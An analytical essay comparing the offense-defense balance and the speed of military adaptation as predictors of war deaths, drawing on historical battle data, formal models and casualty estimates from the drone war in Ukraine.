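In a 1978 article, Robert Jervis wrote that offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy an enemy's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. He divided this into two questions. The first is whether a state has to spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on attacking forces. The answer mainly affects arms races. The second is whether it is better to strike first or to wait, given the forces both sides already have. The answer affects how dangerous a crisis is.

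Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, calls a period offense-dominant if conquest is easier than usual. He doesn't require conquering a country to be easier than defending it, because it almost never is. One of his measures is the chance that a determined aggressor could conquer a state with similar resources.

In the same year, Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann proposed measuring the balance by dividing the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory by the cost of the defender's forces. If a defender's army costs $10 billion and an attacker would have to spend $30 billion to beat it, the ratio is three. A new weapon that lowered the ratio to two would shift the balance toward offense.

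Van Evera mentions another possible measure, the ratio of losses when a force attacks a defender of equal cost. This is close to the casualty exchange ratio, but historians rarely know what the two armies cost, so they usually compare casualties without adjusting for cost.

These measures can give different results for the same battle. In the Second Battle of Champagne in 1915, both ground and casualties favored the defender. French attackers had a local superiority of three to one but failed to break through, and they lost between one and a half and two men for every German, according to estimates cited by Bressler, Trager and Dafoe in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*. The German commander, Erich von Falkenhayn, planned to exploit the defender's advantage at Verdun in 1916 by seizing high ground and making the French counterattack under his guns. He expected to lose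 two men for every five Frenchmen. Instead, the battle became a stalemate that lasted almost a year, with over 700,000 casualties split fairly evenly. Verdun was a success for the defense in terms of ground, but close to a draw in terms of casualties. It is also unclear which side was attacking, since Falkenhayn meant to advance a short way and then defend.

Scholars also disagree about what the balance should include. Bressler and colleagues include everything that helps an attacker or a defender win except the quantity of arms, so geography, nationalism and doctrine all count. In 1940, for example, Germany put nearly all its armor into ten independent divisions, while France spread more of its tanks among the infantry. A German attack on France therefore had better prospects than a French attack on Germany.

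On this definition, an army that adapts its doctrine to a new weapon changes the balance, so doctrinal lag becomes one of the balance's causes instead of a competing predictor. A fair comparison of the two predictors needs a narrower definition of the balance, limited to technology and geography.

### How the balance could affect deaths

Van Evera gives ten reasons why easy conquest makes war more likely. Greedy states expect to win easily, and frightened ones try to seize better borders before a neighbor does. Striking first also gives a larger advantage. Suppose a surprise attack would turn an enemy's two-to-one superiority into a two-to-one inferiority. If conquest takes three times the defender's strength, neither side can conquer the other before or after the surprise. If it takes only one and a half times, the enemy could conquer the attacker before the surprise, but the attacker could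 conquer the enemy after it.

The political scientist James Fearon objected that easy conquest should also make governments careful, because a war could destroy their own state. Van Evera accepts the logic but finds very few leaders who reasoned that way.

Once a war has begun, a strong offense may save lives by letting one side win quickly, while a strong defense can prolong the killing, as it did on the Western Front. A shift toward offense could therefore raise or lower expected deaths.

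Leaders act on what they believe about the offense-defense balance, so the most dangerous situation is one in which defense is strong but they think it is weak. Bressler and colleagues list six invasions that were meant to be quick but turned into years of attrition, including the Austro-Hungarian attack on Serbia in 1914, the German attack on the Soviet Union in 1941 and the Iraqi attack on Iran in 1980.

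### When a stronger offense does less harm

Bressler and colleagues put these effects into a formal model of two identical states. Each state has resources worth 1 a year and spends *a* of them on arms. In peacetime the states share a disputed prize worth *v* a year. A war eliminates the loser. The winner keeps the whole prize, gains territory worth *t* a year and no longer needs an army, but pays a yearly cost *c*. Both states value a payoff next year at a fraction *d* of the same payoff now. Attacking a state that would otherwise remain at peace pays if

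**1 − a + p × [v − c + d(1 + t)] ÷ (1 − d) > (1 − a + v/2) ÷ (1 − d)**

where *p* is the attacker's chance of winning. The left side is the value of attacking and the right side is the value of peace. A shift toward offense raises *p* for the same level of arms.

In an invented case with a = 0.1, v = 0.4, c = 0.3, t = 0.5 and d = 0.9, attacking is worthwhile only if the chance of winning is above about 70 percent. If both states have to spend 0.2 on arms, the threshold falls to about 63 percent because the extra spending makes peace less attractive. If arms spending stays at 0.1 but the cost of war is above 0.74, a state would not attack even if it were certain to win. Bressler and colleagues call this the Pyrrhic victory condition and suggest that nuclear weapons could produce it.

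In fuller versions of the model, states choose how much to arm, and a war is a series of operations. When defense is very strong, a small army is enough to deter an attack, so keeping the peace costs little. As offense gets stronger, deterrence requires more arms, and both states become poorer even without fighting. If offense keeps getting stronger, deterrence eventually fails and war is the only outcome.

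Beyond that point, a still stronger offense can make the states better off, for two reasons. Extra arms improve the chance of victory most when neither attack nor defense has an advantage, so states put the most resources into wars when the two are nearly balanced. A stronger offense also makes each operation more likely to end the war. Raising that chance from one in ten to one in two cuts the average war from ten operations to two. Welfare therefore falls and then rises as offense gets stronger, though it is highest where defense is strongest.

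Bressler and colleagues see this pattern in Japan's warring-states period, from about 1467 to 1600. Warlords struggled to take and hold large territories, and civil war lasted more than a century. New technology and better military organization then allowed three successive leaders to unify the country, and the long peace of the Edo period followed.

Deaths would follow a different curve from welfare in the model, because spending on arms lowers welfare without killing anyone, and a conquered state gets a payoff of zero however many of its people died. Deaths would be zero while deterrence held, jump when it failed, and then fall as wars became shorter. Moving from an expensive peace to a quick war might raise welfare in the model even though it would kill people.

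The model also has only two states, so one conquest ends the danger for good. With more states, easy conquests can lead to a much larger war, as when Germany overran Poland, Norway and France in quick campaigns in 1939 and 1940, then invaded the Soviet Union in 1941.

### Whether the balance predicts war

Van Evera tested the theory on European history by rating how much conditions favored aggressors in eight periods, and how much leaders thought they did. The ratings combine military factors with diplomatic ones, such as whether other powers would help a victim.

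| Period | Balance favored | Leaders thought it favored | War among great powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1792 | In between | In between | Medium |
| 1792–1815 | Aggressors | Aggressors | High |
| 1816–56 | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
| 1856–71 | Aggressors | Aggressors | Medium |
| 1871–90 | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
| 1890–1918 | Defenders | Aggressors | High |
| 1919–45 | Aggressors | Aggressors | High |
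| 1945–1990s | Defenders | Defenders | Low |

Van Evera concludes that war follows the perceived balance more closely than the real one. But his ratings of the two differ only in 1890–1918, so this conclusion depends on that period and, in practice, on the First World War. He also made the ratings himself, knowing which periods had been violent. Fearon, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, described an earlier version of the test as "back-of-the-envelope" and thought the hypothesis deserved a more systematic test.

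These ratings also depend heavily on diplomacy. In 1856–71 the military balance favored neither offense nor defense, so a forecaster who looked only at weapons would have missed the advantage Van Evera says aggressors had. He attributes it mainly to Britain and Russia standing aside while France and Prussia attacked their neighbors.

*Offense-defense theory* (2005), a study in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, statistically tested whether the offense-defense balance explains international conflict better than other theories do. The results cast doubt on offense-defense theory and indicated that other explanations play an important role.

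*Offense–Defense Balance, War Duration, and the Security Dilemma* (Nilsson 2012) analyzed wars from 1817 to 1992. The results contradicted the theory's expectation that wars are shorter when offense has the advantage. This is also a problem for the U-shaped model, in which shorter wars are one of the two reasons welfare recovers.

The model may still be correct, because Nilsson tested a single balance for the whole international system, while Bressler and colleagues define the balance for a particular pair of states. In 1940 the German army faced France across a land border and Britain across the English Channel. Averaging over such different pairs could hide a real effect. But if the effect appears only in particular pairs, a forecaster will not learn much about the next war from knowing that an era favors offense.

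### Four hundred years of battles

Battle records allow a direct comparison of the offense-defense balance with casualty rates. *Trends in Land Combat (TLC)* (Helmbold 1998), written for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, fits trend lines to about 400 years of battles.

| Measure | Definition | Average change per year |
|---|---|---|
| Casualty exchange ratio | Attacker's casualties ÷ defender's | No trend; median about 0.85 |
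| Casualties per battle | Number on each side | −0.7% |
| Casualty fraction | Casualties ÷ initial strength | −0.4% |
| Bitterness | Roughly the geometric mean of the two sides' casualty fractions | −0.43% |
| Battle duration | Days | +0.4% |
| Intensity | Bitterness ÷ duration in whole days | −0.8% |

If one side loses 20 percent of its soldiers and the other loses 5 percent, the bitterness of the battle is the square root of 0.20 × 0.05, or 10 percent. If the battle lasts two days, its intensity is 5 percent a day.

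After 400 years at these rates, casualties per battle would be about 6 percent of their original level and intensity about 4 percent. But roughly half of the fall in intensity comes from longer battles, so a soldier's risk on a given day fell about twice as fast as the risk over a whole battle.

The median exchange ratio of 0.85 means that attackers lost about 85 men for every 100 the defenders lost. Defenders can prepare their ground and fight from cover, but Helmbold suggests that attackers do better on average because they choose when and where to fight and can break off a failing attack. Counting prisoners as casualties may also lower the ratio, because when a defending force surrenders, all its captured men count as defender casualties.

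Individual battles differ widely from these averages. The trend line explains only about a third of the variation in intensity, and many defenders lost a smaller share of their men than the average attacker did. Who won matters much more than who attacked. On average, the loser's casualty fraction was more than double the winner's.

Large and bloody battles were also more likely to be remembered, especially from earlier centuries, so the records make early warfare look worse than it was. Helmbold still thinks the fall in casualties is real, but he is less sure that armies in battle became smaller. He suspects that most of the fall in intensity came after the mid-1800s, which would fit the Dupuy Institute's later figures, but his data support this only weakly.

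### What a constant exchange ratio can explain

The offense-defense balance may have little to do with how deadly battles are. In Helmbold's figures, the exchange ratio stayed the same for 400 years while intensity fell by more than 90 percent, so the ratio cannot explain the fall.

This reasoning is sound for the exchange ratio itself. A battle in which attackers lose 850 men and defenders lose 1,000 has the same ratio as one in which they lose 85 and 100. If both armies learn to take cover, casualties can fall sharply without changing the ratio. Helmbold gives this kind of explanation for the decline. Like Lawrence, he thinks protection improved faster than weapons did.

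But other measures of the balance did change. The number of defenders relative to attackers fell by about 0.3 percent a year, while the exchange ratio stayed the same. This could mean that defense had become stronger, so that attackers needed relatively more men to do as well as before. However, the fraction of their army that defenders lost rose by about 0.25 percent a year relative to the fraction that attackers lost, so the same battles can also support the conclusion that defense had become weaker.

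Commanders' choices may also keep the exchange ratio steady. If a new weapon makes frontal attacks disastrous, generals who understand this will attack only where they expect to do well, and the battles they avoid never enter the database. A trend line over 400 years can also miss shifts that last a few decades and then reverse, like those in Van Evera's ratings.

Battle data also leave out the balance's possible effects on how often wars start and how many states join them. According to Helmbold, battle deaths in wars between states rose by about 0.5 percent a year from 1820 to 1979, even though casualties per battle fell over the longer period. The two world wars may account for much of this rise. Growing participation may also have contributed. Helmbold measures participation as a country's population multiplied by the months it spent fighting, and it grew at about the same rate as the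 world's population.

### Whether the balance ever changes

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues that the offense-defense balance rarely changes, even during technological revolutions. His main evidence is a graph of the share of the world's population killed in war each year since 1400. The rate varies widely from year to year but has almost no long-run trend, even though armies went from swords and horses to tanks and aircraft. Tabarrok suggests that the balance is stable because attackers also have to defend, as an invader must do to hold the territory it takes. He concludes that anyone who expects AI to upset the balance needs strong evidence.

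*Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, a reply to Tabarrok, argues that deaths in war do not measure the balance. The balance usually describes a pair of states fighting over a particular territory. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* suggests that it may also depend on how much those states invest. Deaths can be high because easy conquest causes many wars, or because strong defenses make wars long. The death rate could therefore stay steady even if the balance changed greatly.

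The reply proposes looking at changes in territory instead. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30 percent of the world's land, far more than any four political units could have controlled in prehistory. Conquest may therefore have become easier over the very long run, but states have also grown by purchase and federation, so territory is an imperfect measure too.

According to the reply, the worst wars have also become deadlier. Before 1600, no conflict on the graph killed more than 100 people per 100,000 of the world's population, but several have since. One commenter instead attributed the rise to wars that involved more of the world at once. The English Civil War killed about 4.5 percent of the country's population, by the commenter's figure, but barely affected the world total. The world wars could produce a higher global death rate even if each country lost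 a smaller share of its people.

The reply is right that Tabarrok's graph does not show a stable balance, but the graph is still evidence against using the balance to forecast deaths. Machine guns, railways and tanks all changed how easily armies could take ground, at least for a time, yet the global death rate shows no lasting trend. A forecaster who knew that a new technology favored attackers might have some idea what kind of war to expect, but would still not know whether more people would die.

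## Adaptation speed as a predictor, and how the two compare

Adaptation speed is more directly connected to casualties than the offense-defense balance is. To use it, a forecaster needs a way to measure it before the losses are counted.

### Timing an army's response

One candidate predictor is the time between the first reports of a new threat and the day troops receive a changed manual or a working countermeasure. *Adaptation War* (Ryan, 2025) describes such a gap in Western armed forces as they move from recognizing a problem to identifying a solution and putting it into practice. *The Dynamics of Doctrine* (Lupfer, 1981) breaks the German army's process of adaptation in the First World War into smaller steps. Commanders noticed a need for change, asked front-line units for ideas, and defined, distributed and enforced the new method. They then altered organization and equipment, trained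 the troops and checked the results. Many of these steps leave dated documents, so an analyst can see where an army is slow.

The measured speed of adaptation depends heavily on the chosen start and end points. Trench warfare had set in by November 1914, and the German high command published its first selection of lessons on field fortification seven months later, in June 1915. But those lessons still required troops to hold the front line. The army did not adopt elastic defense until December 1916, 25 months after trench warfare set in but only five months after the Battle of the Somme began.

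A written order may also change very little. Lupfer recounts that the French commander, Joffre, warned against crowding the front line as early as January 5, 1915, but his subordinates were reluctant to thin it out for fear of losing ground. *The Introduction of New German Defensive Tactics in 1916-1917* finds that doctrine evolved in stages, through combat, after-action reports, personalities and the high command's wish for more control, so no single date marks the change. A better end point for measuring the lag would be the day when, say, half of the exposed units have trained in the new method or received the countermeasure.

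Small formations can adapt much faster than whole armies. *Military Adaptation in War* (Murray 2009) notes that the German general Heinz Guderian began the fighting around Sedan in May 1940 with his tanks massed separately from his infantry, but was using them together within three days.

Some signs of how fast a military will adapt are visible in peacetime. Murray and Barry Watts argued that armed forces that respect evidence in their exercises recognize the real conditions of war sooner. They contrasted these forces with the RAF, which had not properly tested whether its crews could find a target. *The Quick and the Dead*, by Clark, Crone and Patt, lists delays in the American system that an auditor could time today: weeks for classification reviews, months to move funds and years to approve major programs.

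Measuring adaptation speed in advance avoids confusing cause and effect. Murray concludes that most armed forces adapt only after great losses. If so, heavy casualties cause adaptation, and a comparison of past wars might show that the forces that adapted fastest lost the most people.

### What a delay costs

Suppose that a new weapon multiplies the daily casualty rate *r* of a force of *N* people by *m*, and that the excess then shrinks as the force adapts. The time constant *τ* (tau) is the number of days the excess takes to fall to about 37 percent of its starting level. Over *T* days, the casualties beyond those the force would have suffered anyway are

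**excess casualties = N × r × (m − 1) × τ × (1 − e^(−T/τ))**

A hypothetical army of 500,000, kept at that strength by replacements, normally has 500 casualties a day, or 0.1 percent. A weapon that triples the rate adds 1,000 a day at first. Over a year, the excess is about 59,900 if τ is 60 days and about 230,700 if τ is 365 days. Ordinary casualties would come to 182,500 in either case, so the total is about 242,400 for the army that adapts faster and about 413,200 for the slower one.

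If the army instead learned nothing for 60 days and then received a perfect countermeasure, the excess would be 60,000, almost the same as with gradual learning and a τ of 60. A measured response time can therefore serve as a rough estimate of τ, provided the countermeasure works.

In a long war, excess casualties from the new weapon are a smaller share of the total. Over four years at the same ordinary rate, the army has 730,000 casualties unrelated to the new weapon. The fast learner's excess is still only about 60,000, or 8 percent of its total, while the slow learner's is about 358,000, or a third of its total.

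French deaths in the First World War show a similar dilution. About 300,000 French soldiers died in the last five months of 1914. At the average rate for the rest of the war, about 20,000 a month, around 100,000 would have died. The excess of some 200,000 is 16 percent of the army's 1.24 million deaths. That share probably overstates the effect of the initial lag, because armies on the move would have suffered heavily in 1914 even with better tactics.

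The model optimistically assumes that replacements know what the soldiers they replace had learned, though new arrivals often have to learn it for themselves. It also leaves out the enemy's casualties and treats the length of the war as fixed.

### When new threats keep coming

In a long war the enemy usually has more than one surprise. If a new threat arrives every *k* days and pushes the casualty rate back up to *m* times normal, the excess never disappears. Its daily average becomes

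**average excess per day = N × r × (m − 1) × (τ/k) × (1 − e^(−k/τ))**

Here τ and k matter only through their ratio. The table uses the same invented army.

| Time constant τ (days) | Days between new threats, k | τ/k | Average excess casualties per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 360 | 1/3 | 317 |
| 20 | 360 | 1/18 | 56 |
| 20 | 60 | 1/3 | 317 |
| 120 | 60 | 2 | 787 |

An army that learns six times as fast as before is no better off if new threats also come six times as often. But it is still much better off than it would be at its old speed, with 787 extra casualties a day. So heavy losses in an army that adapts very quickly don't show that adaptation is useless.

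There is some evidence on how often threats change. Lynch quotes an American report from the end of the First World War that found few types of fighter aircraft stayed superior for more than six months. If k is 180 days, τ must be 60 days to keep τ/k at one-third. Clark and colleagues write that electronic warfare, communication networks and drone payloads in Ukraine change over weeks. If a new threat arrived every three weeks, τ would have to be seven days. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) reports that development cycles there have shrunk from years to months. That is slower than the changes Clark and colleagues describe, perhaps because building a whole new system takes longer than changing a radio setting or software.

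Lynch expects software to speed up adaptation, because an update can reach a whole force about as quickly as an email. But the enemy can update its software too, so both τ and k may fall, and the casualty rate could stay the same.

Since the enemy largely determines k, the ratio compares one side's learning with the other's. This gap matters most for who wins. Clark and colleagues claim that the faster learner can win decisively even against an opponent with better weapons. That may be right, but a decisive victory can involve few casualties or many. When both sides adapt quickly, neither may win. In From the Crow's Nest's *Adaptation as Advantage in Modern Warfare*, Clark attributes part of the stalemate in Ukraine to Russia's having learned to keep up. Rapid adaptation on both sides could lower daily losses and still raise the total by prolonging the war.

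The most ambitious attempt to connect the gap to deaths comes from a physicist's team. Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks*, studied the days on which insurgents killed at least one coalition soldier in each province of Afghanistan and Iraq. In many provinces these fatal days came closer and closer together, roughly according to the rule

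**nth interval = first interval × n^(−b)**

If the first interval is 100 days and b is 0.5, the 25th interval is 20 days.

To explain this, Johnson and colleagues imagine a race in which the insurgents' lead grows or shrinks by one step at random. Fatal days occur more often as the lead grows. After n steps, the typical distance from the starting point is about the square root of n, which gives a b of 0.5. If the coalition matched every insurgent advance at once, b would be about zero, and if it never responded, b would be 1. The values for actual provinces scatter widely around 0.5. In this model, the insurgents' speed matters only relative to the coalition's.

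The team also found that b was higher where the first interval was longer, and used this to forecast later fatal days from the first interval alone. Even the worst forecasts had the right order of magnitude. But the fitted line implies that provinces converge on an interval of about 24 days by around the 13th fatal day, however long their first interval was. Some of this convergence could be chance, because a province whose first interval happened to be very long will usually have shorter ones afterward. A bigger weakness is that Johnson and colleagues inferred the insurgents' lead from the fatal days it was supposed to explain, rather than measuring it directly. They also counted a day with one death the same as a day with twenty.

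### Biddle's theory of force employment

The political scientist Stephen Biddle instead argues that whether an army survives modern firepower depends mostly on force employment, meaning how it uses its troops and weapons. He calls the successful version the modern system. Attackers move in small groups from cover to cover while supporting fire keeps the defenders' heads down. Defenders hide, spread out in depth and hold reserves back for a counterattack. European armies had worked out the essentials by 1918.

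All of this reduces the number of people a weapon can hit. As weapons become deadlier, an army that has not mastered the modern system suffers increasingly heavy losses, while the results of fighting between two armies that have mastered it change surprisingly little. The system is hard to learn because it requires small units to act on their own and many kinds of troops to work together. Some governments also distrust soldiers who are that independent.

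Biddle's theory concerns an army's skill at a given moment, while adaptation speed measures how fast that skill changes. In the decay model, better initial skill lowers m and faster learning lowers τ. If the invented army were trained well enough that the new weapon only doubled its casualty rate, its excess casualties over a year with a τ of 60 would be about 29,900 instead of 59,900. Halving τ instead would reduce the excess by almost the same amount. A forecaster who tracks only the speed of learning could therefore predict too many casualties for an army that had little left to learn.

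The theory also competes with the usual account of the offense-defense balance. In *Rebuilding the foundations of offense-defense theory*, Biddle (2001) argues that the balance depends more on tactical and strategic choices than on technology, and reports that this account outperforms the usual one in tests.

His fullest evidence is in a 2004 book, *Military Power*. The Ashbrook Center's *Transformation*, a review of the book, notes that he chose three battles or campaigns that seemed to favor rival theories based on numbers or technology:

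- In March 1918, technology was supposed to favor the defense, but German troops broke through British lines in Operation Michael. The British had packed too many men into their forward positions.
- In July 1944, the British had far more tanks and aircraft than the Germans in Normandy, but Operation Goodwood failed against a deep German defense.
- In the Gulf War of 1991, fewer than 240 of nearly 800,000 coalition troops died. Many observers credited technology, but Biddle thinks it was so effective because the Iraqis had prepared their positions badly.

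Biddle then turned to statistics and computer simulation. In simulated reruns of a tank battle from the Gulf War, American losses rose sharply when the Iraqis made fewer mistakes, and also rose when the Americans lost some of their technical advantages. The simulation therefore supports an interaction between skill and technology better than skill alone.

Hickman (2020), in *The Future of Warfare Will Continue to Be Human*, uses another of Biddle's results to argue against relying on AI for victory. The side with better technology won eight of 16 wars between 1956 and 1992. Hickman compares this to a coin toss, but 16 wars are too few to show that the odds are even. The same result would not be surprising if the side with better technology had a 30 or 70 percent chance of winning each war.

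*On the Production of Victory* (2002) analyzed battles from 1600 to 1973 and found that numerical superiority remained crucial throughout. This conflicts with any claim that force employment matters far more than army size. It conflicts less with Biddle's own argument, in which numbers help an army that knows how to keep its soldiers alive long enough to use them.

Force employment is also hard to judge before a war. The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) reports that Biddle himself called the record of predictions based on it "poor". Analysts can count tanks from satellite photographs, but they often can't tell that an army fights badly until it is fighting. Skill may therefore be of limited use to a forecaster even if it explains past casualties very well.

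### The three technologies compared

| | Machine guns and artillery | Railways | Bombing of cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offense-defense balance | Strongly favored defenders once they had trenches | Favored the faster attacker for some weeks, then often the defender | Seemed to favor the bomber; in practice varied with radar, darkness and escorts |
| Doctrinal lag | Weeks to learn to dig in, about three years to learn to attack | About 20 years for moving troops, longer for supplying them | British civilians were partly prepared by 1940; bomber crews took years to learn to find and survive their targets |
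| Daily losses | Very high in 1914, lower in the trenches, higher again in 1918 | Little direct effect | Far below the forecast in Britain in 1940, far above it per ton in Tokyo in 1945 |
| Total deaths | About three-quarters of French deaths came after the first five months | Higher, through bigger armies and longer wars | Rose with the tonnage dropped and the skill of the attackers |

Adaptation speed is the better guide to daily losses. It helps explain both the fall in French deaths after 1914 and the low death rate per ton of bombs in Britain. But adaptation can also raise losses, so a forecaster needs to consider who is adapting and to what. Daily losses rose in 1918 because both sides had learned to attack, and the raid on Tokyo was so deadly partly because American crews had changed their methods.

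The offense-defense balance predicts the length of the First World War better than adaptation speed does, because the defenders' advantage outlasted years of rapid learning. The evidence for the balance as a predictor is weaker in other wars. With railways, the advantage could shift between attacker and defender within a single campaign, and Nilsson's data contradict the expectation that a strong offense makes wars short.

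Adaptation speed is of little use for predicting whether a war will start, so the offense-defense balance is the better predictor there almost by default, though its record is mixed. According to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, a quantitative test by Karen Adams found offense-defense theory reasonably reliable for conflicts between great powers but not for those involving lesser states. The theory also became less reliable over time unless the analysis allowed for changes in lethality, protection and deterrence.

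Neither predictor forecasts total deaths well. Railways are the clearest example. A forecaster could have known both the balance and the Prussian army's progress with its timetables and still missed the railways' main effect, which was to put more people in the field for longer. The balance affects the number of days of fighting, and adaptation may too, but political decisions also determine how many people a state sends and when it stops.

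Three cases are a weak basis for these conclusions, and they are not independent, since machine guns, railways and aircraft all played a part in the First World War. Historians also remember these technologies partly because armies struggled with them. A fairer sample would include weapons that armies absorbed without much trouble, such as the American 105 mm howitzer. Both predictors are also defined loosely enough that someone who already knows how many people died can usually find a version of either one that fits.

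Two forecasts made in advance provide a better test. Bloch expected soldiers to learn to dig in, while the British Air Staff treated casualties per ton of bombs as fixed. Bloch predicted daily losses much more accurately, though part of the Air Staff's error came from bombs that missed the cities. Both underestimated how long the attacks would go on.

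## Drones in Ukraine: fast adaptation with high losses

In most of the earlier cases, armies needed years to master a new weapon. In Ukraine, both sides change their drones and defenses within weeks or months, but this does not seem to have been enough to keep losses down. Ukraine's count of Russian casualties reached its highest monthly total in November 2026, nearly five years after the invasion.

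### From radio links to cables and cameras

*Innovation and Adaptation* (Bolton and Nagl, 2026) describes how Ukraine began with civilian drones and came to rely on armed ones because it lacked artillery. The typical weapon is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers into its target using live video.

Both armies learned to jam the radio link between pilot and drone, so drone makers looked for ways to do without it. Some drones use a fiber-optic cable that unwinds behind them. The cable is immune to radio jamming but adds weight and limits range. Other drones use machine vision, in which software recognizes the target in the camera's picture and guides the last part of the flight. *Russian Blood and Treasure*, a 2026 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes one such drone, the Hornet, which costs about $6,000, flies up to 150 kilometers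 and needs no satellite connection.

Jamming does not stop these drones, so armies also try to destroy them in flight. Ukraine uses AI-assisted systems to find and bring down Russian FPV drones, and Russia's Rubikon unit hunts Ukrainian drone operators. Soldiers have also spread out, with Russian infantry now crossing the most dangerous ground in groups of at most about six and trying to slip between Ukrainian positions.

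Clark and colleagues' estimate that adaptation takes weeks applies to radio links and drone payloads. Other changes took longer. The United States gave Ukraine HIMARS, a launcher for satellite-guided rockets, in June 2022, and by 2023 the Russians were routinely jamming the guidance signals, Biddle wrote in Military Times. Ukraine created a separate drone branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, only in 2024.

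### Who counted the dead and wounded

The Ukrainian General Staff publishes a daily estimate of Russian losses. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Total russian combat losses in Ukraine as of November 25, 2026* (2026) puts them at about 1,643,580 since the invasion. EconoTimes' *Ukraine Estimates Record 68,104 Russian Personnel Losses in November* (2026) reports a record 68,104 for that month and notes that the bulletins do not separate the killed from the wounded. These figures are one side's claims about its enemy, and a soldier wounded twice may be counted twice.

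By February 2026, the Russian outlet Mediazona and the BBC had identified 200,186 dead Russian soldiers by name in their independent count (Meduza, 2026). In November, hackers gave journalists death records from Rosstat, Russia's statistics agency. Mediazona's *Leaked Rosstat data reveals 500,000 Russian war dead* (2026) finds that these records include at least 490,000 military deaths up to the end of September. Mediazona judged the records genuine after comparing them with its list of names, probate files, court rulings and Rosstat's published figures.

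Missing soldiers appear in these records only after someone registers their deaths, which can take years. Analysts can use older records to estimate how many deaths are not yet registered. If officials usually register 60 percent of deaths within six months, for example, 6,000 deaths registered by then suggest 10,000 in all. Meduza's *A leak from Russia’s federal statistics agency made it possible to estimate* (2026) compares three totals that allow for the delay: 611,000 from iStories, 670,000 from Novaya Gazeta Europe and 720,000 from Meduza and Mediazona. The iStories total leaves out everyone a court has declared dead. Meduza thinks Novaya Gazeta Europe did not allow for changes that made such declarations easier.

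CSIS's estimate is much lower, at 400,000 to 450,000 Russian dead by June 2026. At the war's average rate of about 13,000 deaths a month, Meduza and Mediazona's total would have been around 680,000 in June, 50 percent above the top of CSIS's range.

Ukrainian losses are less certain because nobody has published a comparable leak. President Zelensky put the dead at 55,000 or more in February 2026, according to The Kyiv Independent. In July he put them at about 50,000, with another 400,000 wounded, according to 24 Kanal's *Украина потеряла около 50 тысяч солдат на поле боя* (2026). A cumulative death toll cannot fall, so these figures must be rough, and they exclude the missing. Radio Svoboda's *Зеленський стверджує, що сили РФ втратили вбитими приблизно 700 тисяч осіб* cites a BBC figure of 200,000 Ukrainian dead, as well as the UALosses project, which lists nearly 100,000 killed and almost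 as many missing.

| Army | Who counted | Type of count | Up to | Killed | All casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | Ukrainian General Staff | Claim about the enemy | December 1, 2026 | Not separated | 1,658,000 |
| Russian | Mediazona | Registered deaths | September 2026 | 490,000 | – |
| Russian | Meduza and Mediazona | Registered deaths plus a model | September 2026 | 720,000 | – |
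| Russian | CSIS | Western estimate | June 2026 | 400,000–450,000 | 1.4 million |
| Ukrainian | Zelensky | Government statement | July 2026 | 50,000, without the missing | 450,000, without the missing |
| Ukrainian | CSIS | Western estimate | June 2026 | 125,000–150,000 | 525,000–625,000 |

CSIS puts the casualty exchange ratio at nearly eight Russians for every Ukrainian in the first half of 2026, up from two or three for much of the war. Between December 2025 and June 2026, the estimates in CSIS's *Russia-Ukraine War in 10 Charts* and earlier CSIS reporting rose by about 200,000 casualties for Russia and 25,000 for Ukraine, which gives the same ratio. But CSIS's range for Ukrainian casualties is 100,000 wide. If they actually rose by 50,000, the ratio was only four to one.

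The share of casualties who die also looks unusually high, at about 30 percent in CSIS's figures. Dividing Meduza and Mediazona's total of 720,000 Russian deaths by Ukraine's casualty claim for November 1 gives about 45 percent. At the historical rate of roughly a quarter, the same casualty claim would imply about 400,000 deaths. Part of the difference may come from uncounted minor wounds, but medical care has also become harder. Bolton and Nagl report that evacuation times have more than doubled and that medics must expect more infected wounds.

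### How many casualties drones cause

CSIS cites estimates that drones cause over 90 percent of Russian casualties. Euromaidan Press, a Ukrainian outlet, attributes up to 90 percent to FPV drones alone. Bolton and Nagl put the share at more than 60 percent of "frontline systems casualties", which may include equipment. CSIS contrasts drone attacks with "human-to-human engagements", with no obvious category for artillery, so its figure may include some casualties from shelling.

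The leaked death records give only limited evidence of how many Russian soldiers drones have killed. Explosions and shrapnel account for 92 percent of recorded Russian military deaths and gunfire for 1.3 percent, according to Meduza's *Blasts and shrapnel account for 92% of recorded Russian military deaths* (2026). By comparison, bullets caused more than a third of treated British wounds in the First World War. The 92 percent includes deaths from shells, mines and bombs as well as drones. Since artillery caused most casualties early in the war, drones' share of all deaths since 2022 must be well below 92 percent.

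*Russia Suffers Record Troop Losses in One Day* (Cole, 2026) reports that Ukraine's drone branch, which publishes its own count, claimed a record 801 Russians killed or wounded in a day in early November 2026. At about the same time, the General Staff claimed 2,980 Russian casualties in a day from all causes. The branch's share was about 27 percent, but other Ukrainian units also fly drones. Drones probably cause most Russian casualties now, though the evidence does not show whether the share is closer to 60 or 90 percent.

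### Casualties per hundred rounds

Biddle argued in 2023 that new technology had changed the war less than it seemed to. He estimated how many casualties artillery causes for every hundred rounds fired:

**casualties per 100 rounds = 100 × total casualties × artillery's share ÷ rounds fired**

His figures were about two for the First World War, three for the Second and eight for Ukrainian artillery since 2022. He saw a steady rise of around 0.05 a year, without a sudden jump, and attributed this to armies' countermeasures, above all dispersion, cover and concealment. Tank losses followed a similar pattern. Russia and Ukraine had each lost more than half of their original tanks in a year and a half, but Germany lost 113 percent of its starting number in 1943 alone.

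Biddle's figure of eight assumes that artillery caused 85 percent of Russian casualties and that the Ukrainian defense ministry's casualty count is accurate. If artillery's share was 60 percent, the figure falls to 5.6. If the ministry's count was also 50 percent too high, it falls to 3.8, not far above the Second World War figure. The leaked death records make such a large exaggeration less likely.

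Even if the figure of eight is right, it is less reassuring than Biddle suggests. It is four times the First World War figure, although soldiers are now much more spread out and each shell should hit fewer of them. Better targeting seems to have more than offset this dispersion.

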